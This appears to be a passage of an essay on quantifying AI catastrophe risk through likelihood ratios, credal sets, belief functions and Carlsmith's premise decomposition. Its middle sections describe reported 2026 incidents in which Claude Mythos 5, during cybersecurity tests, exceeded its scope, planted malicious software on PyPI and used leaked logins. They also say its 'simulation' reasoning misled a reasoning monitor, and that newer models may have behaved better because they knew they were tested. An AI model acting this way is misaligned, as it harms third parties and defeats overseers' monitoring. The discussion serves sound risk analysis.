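The numbers in this example are invented. Someone starts with a 2% credence in AI catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 49. They give the argument about subgoals a likelihood ratio of 3, an observed incident a ratio of 2 and an expert's warning a ratio of 1.5. The product is 9, so the odds become 9 to 49, and the new credence is 9/58, or about 15.5%. The table shows how the result changes with different inputs.

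| Starting credence | Argument | Incident | Testimony | Final odds | Final credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 9 to 49 | 15.5% |
| 2% | 10 | 5 | 3 | 150 to 49 | 75% |
| 2% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| 2% | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 to 49 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 9 to 999 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 9 to 9 | 50% |

Kant was therefore wrong that different kinds of grounds have no common unit. But a common unit is of limited use to people who can't agree on what values to put in the table. Two careful people could choose different values and end up at 2% and 75% without either making an arithmetic mistake.

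### Counting the same ground twice

We can multiply the ratios only if each one takes the previous grounds as given. If the expert was alarmed only by the argument and the incident, which the listener has already counted, the warning was equally probable whether or not a catastrophe is coming. Its ratio is then 1, and the answer is 11% rather than 15.5%, as in the fourth row of the table.

Arguments can also overlap with observations. If the argument about subgoals is right, capable models will sometimes treat people as obstacles. Someone who has already raised their credence because they find this prediction convincing should expect such incidents, whether or not a catastrophe follows. An incident should therefore change their credence less than it changes the credence of someone who had never believed the argument.

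*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a reaction that fits this poorly. Its author had found the arguments for AI risk "intellectually convincing" since 2022 but remained sceptical deep down until hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The author may have overreacted to something the arguments had already predicted. Or the earlier conviction may never have been a high credence in Ramsey's sense, since the author says it led to little action.

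### The ratio for a real incident

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a target machine. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then used login details that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.

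In July, Anthropic said that the first three incidents it found were closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that interpretation. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, editing the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way that favoured continuing the task, and that it had been reckless.

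The likelihood ratio for such incidents is their probability if AI will eventually cause a catastrophe, divided by their probability if it won't. The first probability can't exceed 1, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the second. Someone who thinks such incidents had a 50% chance of happening even if AI never causes a catastrophe can't give them a ratio above 2. To give them a ratio of 10, they would have to put that chance at 10% or less.

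One disagreement is about what caused the incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that the AI safety community has largely treated the events of that summer as an alignment crisis, while cybersecurity practitioners have largely blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions. If ordinary carelessness explains the incidents, their ratio should be close to 1, because companies can also be careless in a world that turns out well. The ratio may still be somewhat above 1, because a company that misconfigures a test may also mishandle a more dangerous system.

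A separate incident makes the configuration error a less satisfying explanation. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own tests, which led to the episode Christiano described in Toronto. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%).

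Hanania (2026) compares most of the worrying incidents to crash tests on cars without seatbelts or airbags, which would be weak evidence about the safety of the cars people drive. The comparison is partly fair, because Anthropic had switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards for the tests and found that they would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But when Anthropic tried a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning's talk of a simulation misled the monitor too. It flagged about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning. So the bias that misled the model would also have made one of the safeguards much less effective.

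People also disagree about whether it is reassuring that the models stuck to their assigned tasks. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the exercise. This lowers the ratio for someone who expects a catastrophe to come from an AI with secret goals. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* treats similar behaviour in an earlier model as worrying, because researchers have feared for decades that an AI would pursue a given task by unwanted means. It argues that a much more powerful system told to solve the climate crisis might decide to eliminate the people causing it.

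The ratio could even be below 1. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the incidents support their view that AI's dangers will emerge gradually, because the misbehaviour became public and provoked a fierce reaction while the agents were still far from causing serious harm. If early warnings like these are more common in worlds where people go on to fix the problem, they are evidence against catastrophe.

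The incidents also affect how much weight other evidence deserves. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic argued in April that its assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment in Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. If an audit catches 90% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 for the claim that the model is dangerous. If it catches only half of them, the ratio is 0.5, which is much less reassuring. In September, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment as severe as it found in Mythos 5. Anyone who relied on clean audits should now trust them less, and for some people this may matter more than the incidents themselves.

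A ratio somewhat above 1 seems reasonable for someone who already knew that models cheat on tests and that companies make mistakes. Someone who had thought ordinary training prevented this sort of behaviour has more reason to be surprised, and could reasonably use a higher ratio.

### Theoretical arguments have no track record

A doctor can get a likelihood ratio by counting. If a test is positive for 90 of 100 sick patients and 10 of 100 healthy ones, a positive result has a ratio of 9. Nobody can do this for the argument about subgoals, because we would need to observe many worlds in which people had invented the argument and know which of them ended badly.

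Bayesians reply that people who change their minds already use a ratio, whether or not they name it. A person who moves from 2% to 10% after reading the argument has multiplied their odds by 49/9, or about 5.4. Once they write that down, they can ask whether an argument that persuasive would really be five times less likely to exist if AI were going to turn out fine. People have produced persuasive warnings about technologies that proved harmless, and remembering some of them might lead the person to lower the figure.

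This is a good reason to write the ratios down, but it doesn't show that they are right. If someone works out the ratio from their new credence, they can't use it to justify that credence. Small errors also compound. If each of the three ratios in the invented example could be too high or too low by up to a factor of two, the product could be anywhere from 1.125 to 72, and the final credence anywhere from 2.2% to 60%. Reporting 15.5% would hide nearly all of that uncertainty.

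### An ideal reasoner has already heard the argument

The axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1. An ideal Bayesian therefore already knows the conclusion of every valid argument from their beliefs. Hearing such an argument cannot change their credence, so the ratio in the example would have to be 1 instead of 3.

Part of the reply is that arguments about AI usually include facts the listener didn't know, such as how companies train their models, and those facts are ordinary evidence. The rest is that real people are not ideal reasoners. Mathematics settles whether the thousandth decimal digit of pi is odd, but a person who hasn't looked it up can sensibly have a credence of 0.5 that it is. A bookmaker who has looked it up could bet against them and be certain to win. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that in cases like this, a middling credence, or none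 at all, can be more reasonable than full confidence without grounds. People may likewise learn something from an argument whose conclusion they could in principle have worked out themselves.

I think this reply succeeds, but it weakens the case for a single number.

In the Dutch book argument, exposure to a sure loss is a sign of irrationality, yet here a sensible person is exposed to one. If coherence is only an ideal that people approach as they think things through, someone still thinking about AI has less reason to suppose that they already have an exact probability of catastrophe.

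### Evidence that leaves the disagreement in place

Bayesians often answer worries about the starting credence by pointing out that people's credences will converge given enough shared evidence. The 2026 LessWrong essay on unprecedented catastrophes argues that this won't happen for AI. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same value based on the available evidence.

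An asteroid impact has a canonical probability, even if nobody has seen an impact of that size. Suppose one astronomer starts with a 50% probability of impact and another with 1%. Because they agree on how orbits work, they also agree that a week of telescope observations has a likelihood ratio of 10,000 in favour of impact. The first astronomer moves to 99.99% and the second to 99%.

For AI, the essay contrasts two outlooks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, replied with a parable in which people welcome an approaching asteroid because they hope it will make them immortal. Both outlooks fit the history of AI so far, so another year without a catastrophe has a likelihood ratio close to 1. If two people start at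 50% and 1%, and the evidence of the next few years has a combined likelihood ratio of 1.5, they end up at 60% and 1.5%.

New evidence can even widen disagreement when people interpret it differently. In tests modelled on the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for two newer models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better in the institute's case because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. Better training would be a reason to lower the estimated danger, while awareness of the test could be a reason to raise it.

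According to the essay, the word "permanent" is also a problem. People who have lost control of AI might still recover it later, so no finite period of observation can confirm that the loss is permanent. A forecaster can substitute a test such as "no recovery within 50 years", but someone who chooses a different period is forecasting a different event.

One reader objected that plenty of relevant evidence already exists. People who argue about AI risk appeal to claims about algorithms, economics and politics, and others can check many of those claims. The reply was that even plenty of evidence doesn't help unless the rival views lead to different predictions.

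Kapoor and Narayanan, who regard AI as a normal technology, acknowledge that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. The events of 2026 therefore counted against part of their view. But they kept most of the rest, so the essay seems right that agreement will be slow, even if its claim that the evidence barely favors one view over another is too strong.

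Ramsey and de Finetti never claimed that coherent people must agree, so none of this refutes them. Each person can still have a precise credence, but they can't present it as the figure that the evidence requires. The essay suggests that rival camps should agree in advance on an observable warning sign, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing resources, and on which way it would shift their credences. If both camps gave that event a likelihood ratio of 20, someone at 1% would move to 17% when it happened, and someone at 10% would move to 69%.

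## Ranges in place of a single number

In the invented example, two careful people could start from the same grounds and reach credences of 2% and 75% in AI catastrophe. Someone who can't find fault with either calculation could choose a number in between or keep the whole range. Philosophers and statisticians have developed rules for reasoning with such ranges, called imprecise probability. These rules build on Keynes's idea that a probability can have numerical bounds without having an exact value.

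### How a credal set works

A credal set is a set of probability functions that together represent one person's state of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee. Each member has a precise and coherent opinion about everything, and the person holds only the views that all the members share. A claim's lower probability is the lowest value that any member gives it, and its upper probability is the highest. In the example, catastrophe has a lower probability of 2% and an upper probability of 75%. Each member's credences in catastrophe and no catastrophe sum to 100%, so the range for no catastrophe is 25% to 98%.

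A set of probability assignments contains more information than the ranges it produces. Suppose a person's set gives a range of 1% to 40% for extinction and 2% to 75% for permanent loss of control. Because the ranges overlap, we can't tell from the ranges alone which event is more likely. But extinction would also permanently end human control, so every assignment in the set makes loss of control at least as likely as extinction.

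When new evidence arrives, Bayes' rule updates each member separately. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3, the member at 2% goes from odds of 1:49 to 3:49, or 5.8%. The member at 75% goes from odds of 3:1 to 9:1, or 90%. The range therefore moves from 2–75% to about 6–90%.

The range has also grown wider, but only in percentage points. The highest odds in the set are still 147 times the lowest, because a likelihood ratio that everyone accepts multiplies all the odds by the same factor. Only very strong evidence brings the percentages together. A likelihood ratio of 1,000, for example, would raise the lowest probability to 95% and the highest to 99.97%.

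The members may also disagree about the evidence itself. If we know only that the ratio lies between 1/2 and 5, the lowest odds fall to 1 to 98 and the highest rise to 15 to 1. The person's opinion is now less definite than it was before the new evidence, with a range of about 1% to 94% and highest odds 1,470 times the lowest.

This happens when the evidence could raise or lower the probability, depending on something else the person doesn't know. An example is the dispute over whether newer Claude models behaved better because of their training or because they knew they were being tested.

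Even precise judgements can produce a range. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that a company builds superintelligence within the decade, and a 50% chance that nobody finds a reliable way to align it in that time. If they have no idea how the two events are related, the probability that both happen could be anything from 10% to 50%. Multiplying the two probabilities to get 30% assumes that the events are independent.

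### Why someone might refuse to pick a number

Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* describes an urn of 100 marbles of unknown colours. The principle of indifference gives black a probability of 1/2 if we list the outcomes as "black" and "not black", but 1/11 if we list them as the eleven basic colour words of English.

The philosopher James Joyce argued in 2005 and 2010 that the real trouble is precision, not the choice of list. Anyone with a precise credence about such an urn would be claiming knowledge they don't have. In another example, the only evidence about a coin is that its chance of landing heads lies between 5% and 95%. Joyce wrote that someone who puts heads at exactly 50% is acting "as if he has some reason to rule out" every other chance (quoted in Schoenfield 2017, *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*). On Joyce's view, the rational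 response is a credal set with a member at every value from 5% to 95%.

The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that people could give a range deliberately, not just because they were undecided. In a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he wrote that refusing to give a number may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that any number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". The statistician Peter Walley similarly thought that with little or no information, no amount of clever reasoning will reveal a most probable hypothesis.

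A range also describes some comparisons better than a single number can. Someone may be unable to say whether AI or an engineered pandemic is more likely to end humanity. If they considered the two exactly equally likely, the slightest new evidence about AI would make them rank one above the other. In practice, most such people would remain just as undecided after a report that raised the odds of an AI catastrophe by 1%. A credal set explains this because some of its members put AI at 2% and the pandemic at 5%, others put AI at 5% and the pandemic at 2%, and a 1% change in the odds reverses neither ranking.

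Defenders of precise credences, accused of claiming knowledge they lack, can reply that the amount of evidence behind a credence shows in how easily it moves. Suppose someone considers every possible bias of a coin equally credible. Before any tosses they put heads at 50%, and a single head raises that to 67%. After 50 heads in 100 tosses they are back at 50%, but one more head raises that only to 50.5%. So a forecaster could report "10%" and add how far a typical piece of news would shift it. That would be very informative, and few people who state a p(doom) do it. But this approach assumes that the forecaster could justify the 10%.

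In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, a stranger pulls three things out of a bag: a regular tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. No number seems right for how confident we should be that the next thing will be toothpaste. Elga thinks we should have a precise credence anyway, for reasons to do with betting.

### A prediction about doomsday from almost no evidence

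The doomsday argument is a case in which a precise starting credence produces a surprisingly strong prediction about human extinction. In the version proposed by the astrophysicist Richard Gott, r is a person's place in the order of all human births, and N is the number of people who will ever be born. The argument, as set out by Benétreau-Dupin (2018), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, has four steps:

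1. There is nothing special about our place in the order, so the probability of r given N is 1/N.
2. We know nothing about N, so its starting probability is proportional to 1/N. This makes it as likely that N lies between one and two trillion as between two and four trillion.
3. Bayes's theorem then gives N a probability density of r/N² for all values from r upwards.
4. The probability that N is at most x is therefore 1 − r/x, which reaches 95% when x is 20r.

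If about 100 billion people have been born so far, we can be 95% sure that the total will never exceed two trillion. This calculation uses no information about asteroids, nuclear weapons or AI.

Most critics attack the first step, the assumption about our place in history. Benétreau-Dupin shows that this isn't enough, because other assumptions also yield a prediction, even the assumption that we come very near the beginning. Benétreau-Dupin attributes the problem to the second step, which uses a single probability function to represent ignorance, and concludes that replacing that function with a set of functions that fall off at different rates yields no prediction.

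The functions in the paper don't quite support this conclusion. They are proportional to 1/N^γ, where γ is greater than 1, so their 95% limit is r × 20^(1/γ), which is always below Gott's limit of 20r.

The conclusion does hold for a set that includes flatter functions. A member that assigns equal probability to every total up to some maximum M has a 95% limit of r × (M/r)^0.95, which is about 700r if M is 1,000r and about 500,000r if M is a million times r. If we have no reason to stop at any particular M, no limit holds for every member, and the set gives no prediction. The set avoids the unearned prediction only if it is wide enough, and a very wide set is hard to narrow even with good evidence.

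### A range that never narrows

Joyce illustrates this problem with a coin whose bias is unknown. If the credal set includes every possible opinion about the coin, the range for heads on the next toss is 0 to 100%. Suppose we then see 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. Anyone would conclude that the coin is close to fair, but the range is still 0 to 100%.

The range stays where it is because some members of the set barely change in response to new tosses. One member might start with a 90% probability of heads, weighted as if it came from ten million earlier tosses. After the 1,000 real tosses, its probability of heads on the next toss is still just under 90%. However many tosses we see, the set includes members that remain close to any given value.

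Philosophers call this belief inertia. Joyce accepts it because someone with no views about a coin also has no views about how the results of tossing it should change their mind: "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance". The same would happen to someone who said that the probability of AI catastrophe could be anything between 0 and 100%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise a probability of 1.7% to 5%, but lower ones would rise to take its place, so no run of clean safety tests or alarming incidents could narrow the range.

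Excluding extreme opinions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose every member must start between 10% and 90%, and none may rule out any interval of possible biases. Vallinder proves that the range still includes everything between 10% and 90% after any series of tosses.

Limiting the weight of each member's initial estimate works better. If each initial estimate counts for no more than ten earlier tosses, 500 heads in 1,000 tosses narrow the range to between 49.5% and 50.5%, even if the range began at 0 to 100%. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues more generally that inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise credences.

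But why ten tosses and not ten thousand? Before we have seen any tosses, the evidence doesn't rule out the stubborn members any more than the others. Anyone who excludes them goes beyond the evidence, which is what Joyce accused precise Bayesians of doing. Vallinder argues that someone who strictly refused to go beyond the evidence would have inert beliefs about nearly everything. In one of his cases, a friend who loves spicy food might order a particular curry tonight. We can be sure that 0.1% is too low for the chance of this and 90% too high, but we have no known chances from which to derive those limits.

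Vallinder concludes that the choice of a starting set is probably largely subjective, or else that the theory needs extra structure, such as weights on the set's members. A defender of ranges can accept a subjective choice, because a range still goes less far beyond the evidence than a single number does. But "2% to 75%" then means the range of opinions that someone thought worth including, and a sceptic at 0.01% can fairly ask why theirs was left out.

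### The coin that blurs

The philosopher Roger White raised a different objection in 2010. In a version adapted to AI, a friend who knows the future paints over the markings on a fair coin. The friend then writes "AI will cause a catastrophe" on one side and "AI will not cause a catastrophe" on the other, putting the true sentence on the heads side. Before the toss, our credence in heads is exactly 50%.

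The coin lands with "AI will cause a catastrophe" facing up. This side is heads if the sentence is true and tails if it is false, so our credence in heads must now equal our credence in catastrophe, which was 2% to 75%. If the other sentence had landed facing up, the range for heads would have been 25% to 98%. Whichever way the coin lands, a precise credence in heads turns into a wide range, an effect called dilation.

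White thinks this is absurd. The sentence seems to be no evidence of how a fair coin landed. In White's own version we know nothing at all about the sentences, so the range for heads becomes 0 to 100% whichever sentence we see. It is strange to start with 50% if we know in advance that we'll end up with that range.

The best reply is that the sentence was already relevant. Someone certain of catastrophe who saw that sentence would know that the coin had landed heads. The sentence is irrelevant only to someone whose credence in catastrophe is exactly 50%. Two people whose credences in catastrophe are 2% and 75% would agree before the toss that heads has a 50% chance. After seeing the sentence, they would disagree widely about whether the coin had landed heads, and neither would have made a mistake. In the same way, a credal set that contains both opinions starts at 50% for heads and then spreads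 into a wide range.

Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine whether a different updating rule, or a ban on credal sets that dilate, would avoid the result. The reply seems good enough that neither change is needed, but dilation raises other problems. Someone with precise credences never expects free information to make their decisions worse, and dilation casts doubt on whether the same holds for someone whose credences are ranges. Dilation also supports Keynes's point that a wider range need not mean less evidence, since the people watching the coin know more after the toss than before. Two reliable witnesses who contradict each other can also leave us with more evidence and a wider range.

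### Scoring a range

The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to report their real credence. Nobody has found a numerical score that does this for ranges, and two simple attempts show why it is difficult.

Suppose we score the range 2–75% by averaging the Brier scores of its endpoints. The range then scores 0.281 if there is no catastrophe and 0.511 if there is one. The midpoint, 38.5%, scores 0.148 and 0.378, which is better in both cases, so forecasters would always do better to report the midpoint than the range. If we instead use the score of whichever endpoint did better, the range scores almost perfectly, but 0–100% scores perfectly whatever happens, so everyone would report that.

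A score is strictly proper if people get their best expected result only by reporting their real credences. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012) proved that no numerical score for imprecise credences is strictly proper. Joyce holds both that credences are rational because of their accuracy and that they should often be imprecise. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) use a slightly more general version of the 2012 theorem to argue that nobody can consistently hold both views.

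Schoenfield gives a short proof of a related result, using an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1 (the best) and changes smoothly as a precise credence changes. If a range scores 0.6 when a coin lands heads, some precise credence in heads also scores 0.6, because the score for heads passes through every value from 0 to 1 as the precise credence rises from 0 to 100%.

If either the range or that precise credence scored higher on tails, nothing could justify the other, which would be less accurate on tails and no more accurate on heads. Someone who thinks that each can be the right response to some evidence must therefore accept that the two tie on tails as well. So for every range there is a precise credence that is equally accurate whatever happens, and accuracy alone can never require anyone to have a range.

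Joyce argued for ranges on the grounds that they respect the evidence, so a defender can accept all this and still say that rationality involves more than accuracy. Schoenfield agrees that defenders of ranges have to say this. That reply is awkward for Joyce, but not for Levi, whose reason for refusing to give a single number wasn't about accuracy. A tie in accuracy also gives no reason to prefer the precise credence.

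Ranges also have a more serious practical drawback. If people use them to forecast smaller harms from AI, it may be hard to tell whether a forecaster is being candid or widening every range to avoid being wrong.

### The endpoints are numbers too

A range of 2% to 75% replaces one precise number with two. If the evidence can't justify 10% rather than 11%, it is unlikely to justify a lower limit of 2% rather than 1.8%. We could give each endpoint a range, but those ranges would have endpoints too. If we instead assign probabilities to the values in the range, we can average them, which gives a single number again. For example, putting half the weight on 2% and half on 75% gives an average of 38.5%.

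The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a credal set is a model of belief, and a model needs only as much detail as its purpose requires. We can ignore the moon when calculating the path of a cannonball but not when calculating the tides, though even then we can leave out Venus. Lyon (2017) also treats credal sets as models of belief. The encyclopedia's reply is reasonable, and it allows a forecaster to round the endpoints of a range.

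A forecaster who gives a range still has to decide where to put its limits, and readers may pay most attention to the upper one. An upper limit of 75% will cause much more alarm than one of 30%. Readers can check the range only if the forecaster also gives the starting credences and likelihood ratios that produced it.

Carr (2019) suggests keeping precise credences and adding uncertainty about which credence the evidence supports. A forecaster could then say, "My figure is 10%, but I'm not at all sure the evidence warrants it." Hinton may have meant something close to this when he called 10% "not unreasonable" but said that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate.

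### Belief and Plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, recommends another way to keep ignorance separate from probability. This approach uses two measures, Belief and Plausibility, that need not equal a probability. They come from the theory of belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

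Lohn explains them with a six-sided die. We have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. In the theory, we divide a total of 1, called mass, according to what we know. We put 1/6 on "star" for the side with the star, 2/6 on "no star" for the two blank sides, and 3/6 on "star or no star" for the three unseen sides. "Star or no star" is true whichever side comes up, so the mass on it favours neither outcome.

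The Belief in a star is the mass committed to it, 1/6. Its Plausibility is all the mass not committed against it, 4/6. To get a single probability, we have to decide how to divide the uncommitted mass. Lohn gets 1/3 by assuming that the unseen sides are like the seen ones. If we assumed instead that each unseen side is as likely as not to have a star, we would get 5/12, or 42%. We can't tell from what we have seen which assumption is right.

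The approach suits testimony. In Lohn's courtroom example, Mrs. Peacock is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard, which gives 80% Belief in his guilt and none in his innocence. If she is unreliable, her accusation isn't evidence either way, so the other 20% stays uncommitted.

Lohn writes an expert's opinion about AI as three numbers that add up to 1: the support for catastrophe, the support for no catastrophe, and ignorance. Very different opinions can give the same p(doom). Lohn discusses a group of forecasters concerned about AI who put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25%. They may have meant [0.25, 0.75, 0], with strong evidence against extinction and no ignorance. But [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] also gives 25% if we compare only the first two numbers. The Plausibility of extinction, which is its support plus ignorance, is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second.

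Sceptics in the same research put extinction at 0.1%. Lohn shows that they could have the same Belief in extinction as the concerned group, 0.0005. The whole disagreement would then be about how strong the evidence against extinction is and how much is unknown. Lohn doubts this explanation because the two groups also gave different arguments. Asking each group how strong the evidence is for and against extinction would settle whether it is correct.

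### Dempster's rule and conflicting experts

Dempster's rule combines evidence from independent sources. We multiply the masses for every pair of statements, one from each source, discard the pairs in which the two statements contradict each other, and scale up the remaining products so they add up to 1.

Suppose Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum, and there was only one killer. The witnesses can't both be reliable, so we discard the 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 probability that they are. That leaves 0.2 for the case where only Mrs. Peacock is reliable, 0.15 for the case where only Miss Scarlett is, and 0.05 for the case where neither is. Dividing each by their total, 0.4, gives a Belief of 50% in Mustard's guilt and 37.5% in Plum's, with 12.5% uncommitted.

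For AI experts, the answer depends on what they mean by the credence they don't assign to catastrophe. Lohn's two invented experts put the probability of catastrophe at 15% and 20%. The table shows the result of Dempster's rule under three interpretations of their remaining credence.

| What the rest of the percentage means | First expert | Second expert | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
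|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | [0.15, 0, 0.85] | [0.2, 0, 0.8] | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | [0.15, 0.85, 0] | [0.2, 0.8, 0] | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against, from experts who are 30% reliable | [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] | [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] | 7.8% | 58% |

The 4.2% in the second row is lower than either expert's figure because, with no ignorance, Dempster's rule multiplies the experts' odds, as a Bayesian would who started at 50%. From that starting point, both 15% and 20% count as evidence against catastrophe. If both experts had instead started at 2% and raised their credences on the basis of separate evidence, that evidence would have likelihood ratios of about 8.6 and 12, and combining it would give 68%. The rule doesn't include a starting credence unless we add one as a further source, and with rare events adding one can change the answer from reassuring to alarming.

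When sources conflict sharply, Dempster's rule can give a perverse result. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, a second is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives a brain tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, so the rule discards the others and assigns it 100%, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

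The rule's defenders can blame the inputs. Each doctor gave the other's main diagnosis no chance, so if both were infallible, a tumour would be the only possibility left. If we treat each doctor as only 99% reliable, the Belief in a tumour falls from 100% to about 1.5%, and meningitis and concussion get 49% each. The defence is fair, but an answer that changes so much between 99% and 100% reliability is not much use when nobody knows how reliable the experts are.

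Yager's rule, which Lohn also describes, treats conflict as ignorance instead of discarding it. In Zadeh's case, it leaves 99.99% of the mass uncommitted. For the experts in the second row of the table, it gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with such different results is an important shortcoming.

### Which method suits mixed grounds

The two methods are related. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets of probabilities can to some extent accommodate other approaches that represent belief by intervals. The die, for example, corresponds to a credal set in which the probability of a star ranges from 1/6 to 4/6. The methods differ mainly in how they combine grounds for belief.

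Credal sets handle a mixture of arguments, observations and testimony better than Dempster's rule does, because they keep the Bayesian protection against counting the same evidence twice. Some distributions in the set can give an expert's warning a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it added nothing new, and others can give it 1.5 or more. Dempster's rule assumes that the sources are independent, and Lohn recommends a different rule, closer to an average, for experts who are judging the same evidence. Hinton and Hubinger fit neither case, because they share some arguments but Hubinger has also worked with unreleased models.

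Belief functions are useful for a single witness with a known record, and for showing how much of an opinion is ignorance. To set the amounts, Lohn suggests asking experts what fraction of the necessary information they have. They can answer for the die because it has six sides and they have seen three. For AI, they would need to know the total amount of necessary information, which Kant said nobody could know when the grounds are of different kinds. A credal set doesn't need that total, but it needs limits on the starting credence and on each likelihood ratio, and no one has measured those either. Lohn describes both probabilities and Beliefs about AI catastrophe as attempts to "quantify the unknowable".

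Even invented limits can show which disagreements matter most. In the example with the 1–94% range, people disagreed about both the starting credence and the likelihood ratio. If they agreed that the ratio was exactly 3, the range would narrow only to 6–90%. If they agreed on a starting credence of 10% but still disagreed about the ratio, it would narrow to 5–36%. They would therefore do better to discuss why some of them started at 2% and others at 75% than to discuss the latest incident.

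## Turning theoretical arguments into probabilities

People who start with estimates of 2% and 75% can look for the source of their disagreement by splitting the argument for catastrophe into premises and giving each one a probability. The probability that two premises, A and B, are both true is P(A) × P(B given A). With more premises, each one gets a probability that assumes all the earlier ones are true, and the product is the probability that they are all true.

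### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses this method to estimate the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Joseph Carlsmith worked at the time for Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk. The argument concerns AI systems that the table calls strategic agents. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking and military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. The table gives Carlsmith's credence in each premise, the running product, and what the final estimate would be if that credence alone were ten percentage points lower or higher.

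| Premise | Credence | Product so far | Answer if 10 points lower | Answer if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Strategic agents become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
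| 4. Some deployed agents seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

Carlsmith reported the product as about 5%. By "existential catastrophe" he meant an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. Anyone who counts permanent loss of control as a catastrophe in itself can multiply only the probabilities of the first five premises, which gives 5.4%.

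Carlsmith gave reasons for each credence. On the third premise, developers select systems that do well on tests without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives, so dangerous tendencies may survive. But training hard against any power-seeking that developers can observe might help a lot. On the fifth, $1 trillion of damage is only about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is very far from disempowering everyone, but a world that had let it happen would be in serious trouble. Carlsmith assigned both premises 40%. These are sensible reasons for a middling number, but they don't favour 40% over 30% or 50%.

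A ten-point change matters most where the credence is low. For example, going from 40% to 50% raises the product by a quarter. Each change in the table, made alone, leaves the product between 3.9% and 6.4%. But if all six credences were ten points lower, the product would be 1.6%, and if all were ten points higher (with the last capped at 100%), it would be 12.7%. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates gave about 1% and 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations came to mind.

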